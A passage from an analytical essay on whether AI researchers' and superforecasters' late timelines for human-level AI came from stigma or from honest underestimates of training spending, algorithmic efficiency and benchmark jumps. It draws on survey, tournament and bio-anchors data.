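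The other 22 people gave probabilities for fixed distances. Their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Someone anchoring on distance would have given the same probability again, and someone whose view hadn't changed would have given a slightly higher one, because the 40 years now ended later. These respondents had instead become more doubtful. The drop was the only significant change in the HLMI answers when Zhang and colleagues tested the two formats separately (p = 0.03), but with several tests on so few people, it could easily be chance.

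Only 84 of the 352 people from 2016 replied, and no similar panel covers the years after ChatGPT. Even so, the steady HLMI date does not prove that opinions were steady, because the people who could be followed changed their answers, and in opposite directions in the two formats.

### Distances as signals

Anchoring doesn't have to involve other people, but Alexander suggests that forecasters choose some distances for the impression they give. Thirty years is far enough away that nobody will ask which current research could produce AI, yet near enough that the forecaster doesn't have to name an obstacle that will hold AI back for centuries. It falls within the listeners' lifetimes, which makes it interesting, but probably after the forecaster has retired. Above all, choosing it lets her show support for science without sounding like "a rosy-eyed optimist who expects miracles".

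On this account, the penalty for an early date is one reason thirty years sounds right. Anchoring is then how the penalty affects forecasts, so it isn't a rival explanation. But a forecaster who says 300 years may seem to dismiss her colleagues' work, so a field that cared about what a date signals would discourage very late dates as well as very early ones.

Anchoring can explain a forecast without stigma when the familiar distance has another source, such as a preference for round numbers or the intervals printed on the form. This seems to have happened in the milestone answers. The 2022 panel put winning at poker, assembling Lego and folding laundry all exactly five years away, though a researcher would seem to lose nothing by saying three. Since people use familiar distances for harmless questions, they probably do so for HLMI too, whether or not early dates are stigmatized.

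The receding-date test cannot separate these causes. In the formula above, $k$ measures how strongly a forecaster is drawn to a familiar distance, and it would be the same whether she feared ridicule or merely liked round numbers. An experiment could separate them by showing some respondents intervals of 10, 20 and 40 years and others 15, 30 and 60, and telling half of each group that their names would appear beside their answers. If the intervals changed the forecasts, part of the anchor would come from the questionnaire. If being named moved people towards thirty years, they would be choosing that distance because others would see their answers.

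A researcher who long ago absorbed the norm that early dates are unserious would pass both tests, because she would say thirty years to anyone. The best way to detect this effect is to compare researchers with people who know as little about timelines but have never worked in AI. If the field's disapproval had taught researchers to give distant dates, they should give later dates than these outsiders. The little evidence available suggests the opposite. In the small, ambiguous samples of public predictions that AI Impacts used to study selection bias, AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field.

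## Real uncertainty and missed trends

People can also give late dates because they honestly expect slow progress. Large AI models require money, chips and efficient training methods, and since 2020 developers have gained all three faster than most forecasters expected. Researchers risk little embarrassment by predicting a large chip budget. If forecasts of these inputs were also too low, some of the late dates for AI can be explained without stigma.

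### The cost of the largest training run

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Researchers call this computing power "compute", and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. XPT participants forecast how much the compute for the largest single AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the superforecasters' medians with the figures behind Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the report that put transformative AI around 2050.

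| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The questions were not identical. For example, the superforecasters' last figure concerns only image recognition, while Cotra's concerns transformative AI. The largest disagreement was about spending. If spending doubles every 8.4 years, $35 million grows to only about $300 million by 2050. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023) reports that superforecasters and experts both expected a cost of about $100–180 million for 2030.

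The $35 million forecast was probably too low on the day the tournament closed. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022. Participants could not have known this, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. Many of them applied a modest multiplier to their estimate of current training costs, and some teams believed those costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Going from $10 million to $35 million is a multiplier of 3.5, which would have given $175 million if applied to $50 million. Much of the error therefore came from not knowing a figure that OpenAI had not published, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their costs private.

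The teams also justified low forecasts by arguing that large companies were cutting costs, that a shortage of training text would keep language models small, and that spending could not keep growing so fast for many more years. These predictions were poor, but the reasons behind them concerned budgets and technology.

Cotra judged that a $1 billion training run by 2025 was consistent with the growth in training compute that OpenAI had described in 2018, and with the resources of companies like Google. Her estimates for the early years were too high. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. She also thought that unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as published ones, which could just about close the gap for 2020. In 2022, after technology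 shares fell, she became slightly less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025, but by August 2023 she again thought it probable.

Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so Cotra's forecast is hard to score exactly. The cost rose about elevenfold in the roughly two years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If it had risen elevenfold again by 2024, the largest run would have cost about $540 million, half of Cotra's figure and fifteen times the superforecasters'. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also concludes that Cotra was close on the growth in spending, based on a comparison John Crox made in 2025 with data from Epoch AI.

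The forecast for 2030 looks worse. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models in 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. That money would pay for data centres that can train many models, but even if a single run accounted for only 1% of a $200 billion investment, it would cost $2 billion, about twenty times what the superforecasters expected.

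The experts first forecast much higher spending than the superforecasters did, then lowered their forecasts after the two groups talked. The superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. One reader of the results saw this as a sign of groupthink, and the experts may well have deferred to people with better forecasting records. So discussion can make informed people's forecasts less accurate, even on a question about spending, where a high answer should not have hurt their reputations.

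### From a missed input to a late date

Cotra's model first estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. It then estimates when developers will have that much "effective compute", which is the compute available multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If the requirement is $D$ orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the current level, and effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

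$$T = \frac{D}{\log_{10} g}.$$

By Astral Codex Ten's figures, Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's data suggest that it grew 10.7-fold. Over three years that gives

$$3.6^3 \approx 47, \qquad 10.7^3 \approx 1{,}225, \qquad \log_{10}\frac{1{,}225}{47} \approx 1.4.$$

After three years developers had about 26 times as much effective compute as the forecast implied, a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude. At the forecast rate they would have needed five and a half years to get that far. The post describes the whole distance to AGI in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes 22 years at the forecast rate but only 12 at the faster one. (Cotra's own median was later than 22 years from 2020, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow down.)

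Most of the gap came from the efficiency of training methods. Cotra had expected it to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra thought progress on such a narrow task would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she lengthened the halving time to two to three and a half years.

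On a logarithmic scale, roughly a quarter of the gap came from Cotra's adjustment to the 16-month figure. About half arose because the figure itself was a poor guide, since later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. The remaining quarter came from growth in compute. If a sense of which dates were respectable influenced her efficiency estimate, it would have done so through the adjustment. She gave technical reasons for that adjustment and acknowledged that others might reasonably adjust the other way. She was also not a poor forecaster, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists her third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

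Different inputs can also account for large disagreements between forecasters. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Their forecast of slower growth in spending contributed most to the shift. But even with their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. They evidently doubted the model as well, so their forecasts of spending and chip prices explain only part of their scepticism.

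Their long-range answers were not very consistent either. The survey at the end of the tournament counted AI as transformative if it caused the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.75% chance by 2070 but, on another question, gave such growth only a 3% chance by 2100. The experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Growth that fast cannot be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so unless different people answered the two questions, some forecasters contradicted themselves. Such contradictions are easier to explain if they had no settled view than if they were hiding one.

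### The jump on MATH

The Hypermind forecasters who underestimated the 2022 MATH score had few results to work from in 2021, only the published scores from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The test's creators wrote that "accuracy is increasing very slowly with model size". They concluded that if this trend continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

They were partly right. Minerva, the Google model that scored 50.3% in June 2022, was larger than GPT-3, but it also relied on methods that were absent from the first MATH results. Google trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its working before answering, and took its most common answer over many attempts at each problem.

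A simple model shows why scores can jump. If a problem takes $n$ steps and a system gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability $p^n$. For six steps,

$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12, \qquad 0.9^6 \approx 0.53.$$

The system has improved moderately on each step, but its score has more than quadrupled. Repeated attempts can raise the score again. If the system reaches the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, the right answer will usually be the most common one. Choosing the most common answer will then usually solve a problem that the system gets wrong on most single attempts.

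A forecaster following the published scores would have seen almost no warning, because there was no steady rise to extrapolate. According to Cotra and Piper, the best published result before Minerva was still about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished one of about 20%.

Forecasters could still have given a wider range. After the result, one participant in an online discussion pointed to the equally sudden rise on LAMBADA and argued that, with so few methods tried on MATH, forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance. The participant admitted to having hindsight, and LAMBADA is a single case, remembered because it fits. A proper base rate would need the early history of many benchmarks. But a low score from the first two or three attempts is weak evidence of what better methods will achieve, and a forecaster can allow for that without expecting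 rapid progress.

The test may also have looked harder than it was. Matthew Barnett read through the problems and thought many, perhaps most, needed only routine calculation. The human volunteers had one hour for 20 problems and worked by hand, so their scores of 40% to 90% probably reflected time pressure as well as difficulty.

Steinhardt, who had organised the contest, learned quickly from the surprise. In mid-2022 he made his own forecasts for the following summer. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. He made these forecasts before ChatGPT was released, when talk of AGI was no more respectable than a year earlier. Two good forecasts by one person are weak evidence, but they are what we would expect if his earlier error came from missing information.

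### One surprise and many early milestones

ChatGPT alone met five of the 2022 ESPAI panel's milestones, and a simple formula shows how much such clustering weakens the evidence from a long list of misses. Suppose a panel gives each of $N$ milestones a probability $p$ of arriving by a certain date, and any two outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the number that arrive is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

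The 2022 ESPAI panel gave each of 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by a particular date, so it should have expected 3.2 of them to arrive by their dates. Alexander counted eight that arrived before theirs. If the milestones are independent, the standard deviation is 1.7, and eight is 2.8 standard deviations above the expected number. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an assumption, the standard deviation is 5.4, and eight is less than one standard deviation above it. The 32 milestones then carry about as much information as three independent ones.

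The Hypermind participants, the 2022 ESPAI panel and the XPT superforecasters all underestimated language models, but they missed the same development at about the same time. Their errors should therefore not be counted as three separate demonstrations that forecasts of AI are too late. Someone who had foreseen the success of language models would have done well in all three because of that one insight.

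Correlated errors alone do not favour honest surprise over stigma, because a bias shared by everyone would also produce them. A more informative test is whether the same forecasters also expected too much progress elsewhere.

### Errors in the other direction

XPT forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not expect everything to change slowly. The superforecasters' forecast for the carbon dioxide captured by machines in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude. That error is slightly larger than the three-year gap in effective compute, and in the opposite direction.

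Forecasts within AI are a better test of the stigma claim than forecasts of climate technology, because hope may be respectable in climate technology but not in AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament, with prize money, of 111 questions about AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall evidence of bias. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, but they overestimated computing hardware and the number of new research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies.

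Reluctance to predict progress in AI should have made all of these forecasts too low, but the errors went both ways, and the optimistic ones were large. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the forecasters' 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With sound forecasts, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. These forecasters were too sure of themselves, which leads to large errors in either direction. Prieto warns that some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. One set concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists use mainly for simulations, and paper counts over a few months depend on conference deadlines.

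The XPT's organisers also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did not beat either rule. The group's median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

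This result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. On AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have been badly wrong. Extrapolation would have helped with training costs, which had been growing for years, but not with MATH, where published scores had barely moved.

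The comparison does show that even selected forecasters improve little on a simple rule after months of work. AI researchers have even less practice at forecasting. Cotra and Piper note that these researchers rarely record predictions, so most never find out how accurate they are. Building a language model also takes different skills from judging how likely someone else is to build a better one within two years.

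Many researchers later said that language models had surprised them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent, said so to a US Senate committee in 2023. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, said progress had caught him completely off guard. As a grantmaker, Cotra heard similar admissions in private from many academics, including some who had already used ChatGPT and were still surprised by GPT-4. Anyone who had been hiding an early forecast now had good reason to reveal it and take the credit. These accounts are anecdotal evidence against shading, but not against an adopted norm, because someone who had never examined the case for early AI would also be sincerely surprised.

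### Arguments for scaling before 2022

The best reply from those who blame stigma is that the surprise was avoidable. People had publicly argued that AI would keep improving as developers used more compute, an idea known as scaling. Cotra's draft is dated July 2020, more than a year before the Hypermind contest closed. She labelled it a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's view, but anyone could read it. In May 2021 she explained the argument on a podcast, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She defined transformative AI there as software that would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. If most researchers ignored this case, they may have found it weak or disreputable.

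Some critics did treat Cotra's report as disreputable and questioned the motives behind it. Astral Codex Ten describes people dismissing it as an attempt to build hype or frighten the public. Others made substantive objections. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on computing continuing to get cheaper, and that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was shaky. Yudkowsky rejected the method although he expected AI sooner than she did, so he can hardly have been avoiding an early date.

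Researchers also don't seem to have thought of scaling as a fringe view. Most respondents to the 2022 NLP survey rejected a strong version of it, but they greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues accepted it. Forecasters doubted scaling even on a question unrelated to AGI. XPT participants only had to estimate training costs in dollars, and their estimates were still far too low.

Fully accepting Cotra's argument would have moved the survey dates by only about ten years. Her median was 2050, and the 2022 ESPAI respondents put HLMI at 2060, though the definitions differ. To reach a date in the 2030s, a researcher would also have had to correct the estimate of algorithmic progress, and there was little evidence for doing so. Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given result was halving every nine months came out only in December 2022.

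A stronger version of the stigma argument is that stigma discouraged research, without making anyone misreport a date or hide an argument. In 2020 Cotra knew of only two papers that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, in a field with thousands of researchers. If forecasting AGI had been a respectable subject, more people might have checked the numbers it depended on and found the mistake sooner. The mistake had a large effect on forecasts. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which allows AI to speed up AI research, gave a median of 2043. When Crox reran it with Epoch AI's figures, it gave 2030.

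Stigma could plausibly explain the lack of published efficiency measurements, but measuring the efficiency of image classifiers is ordinary technical work, and Hernandez and Brown published theirs without needing to mention AGI. The gap could also exist because conferences tend to reward new methods over measurements of old ones. Attributing it to stigma would require finding researchers who dropped such a project, or reviewers who rejected one, because it sounded too much like predicting AGI.
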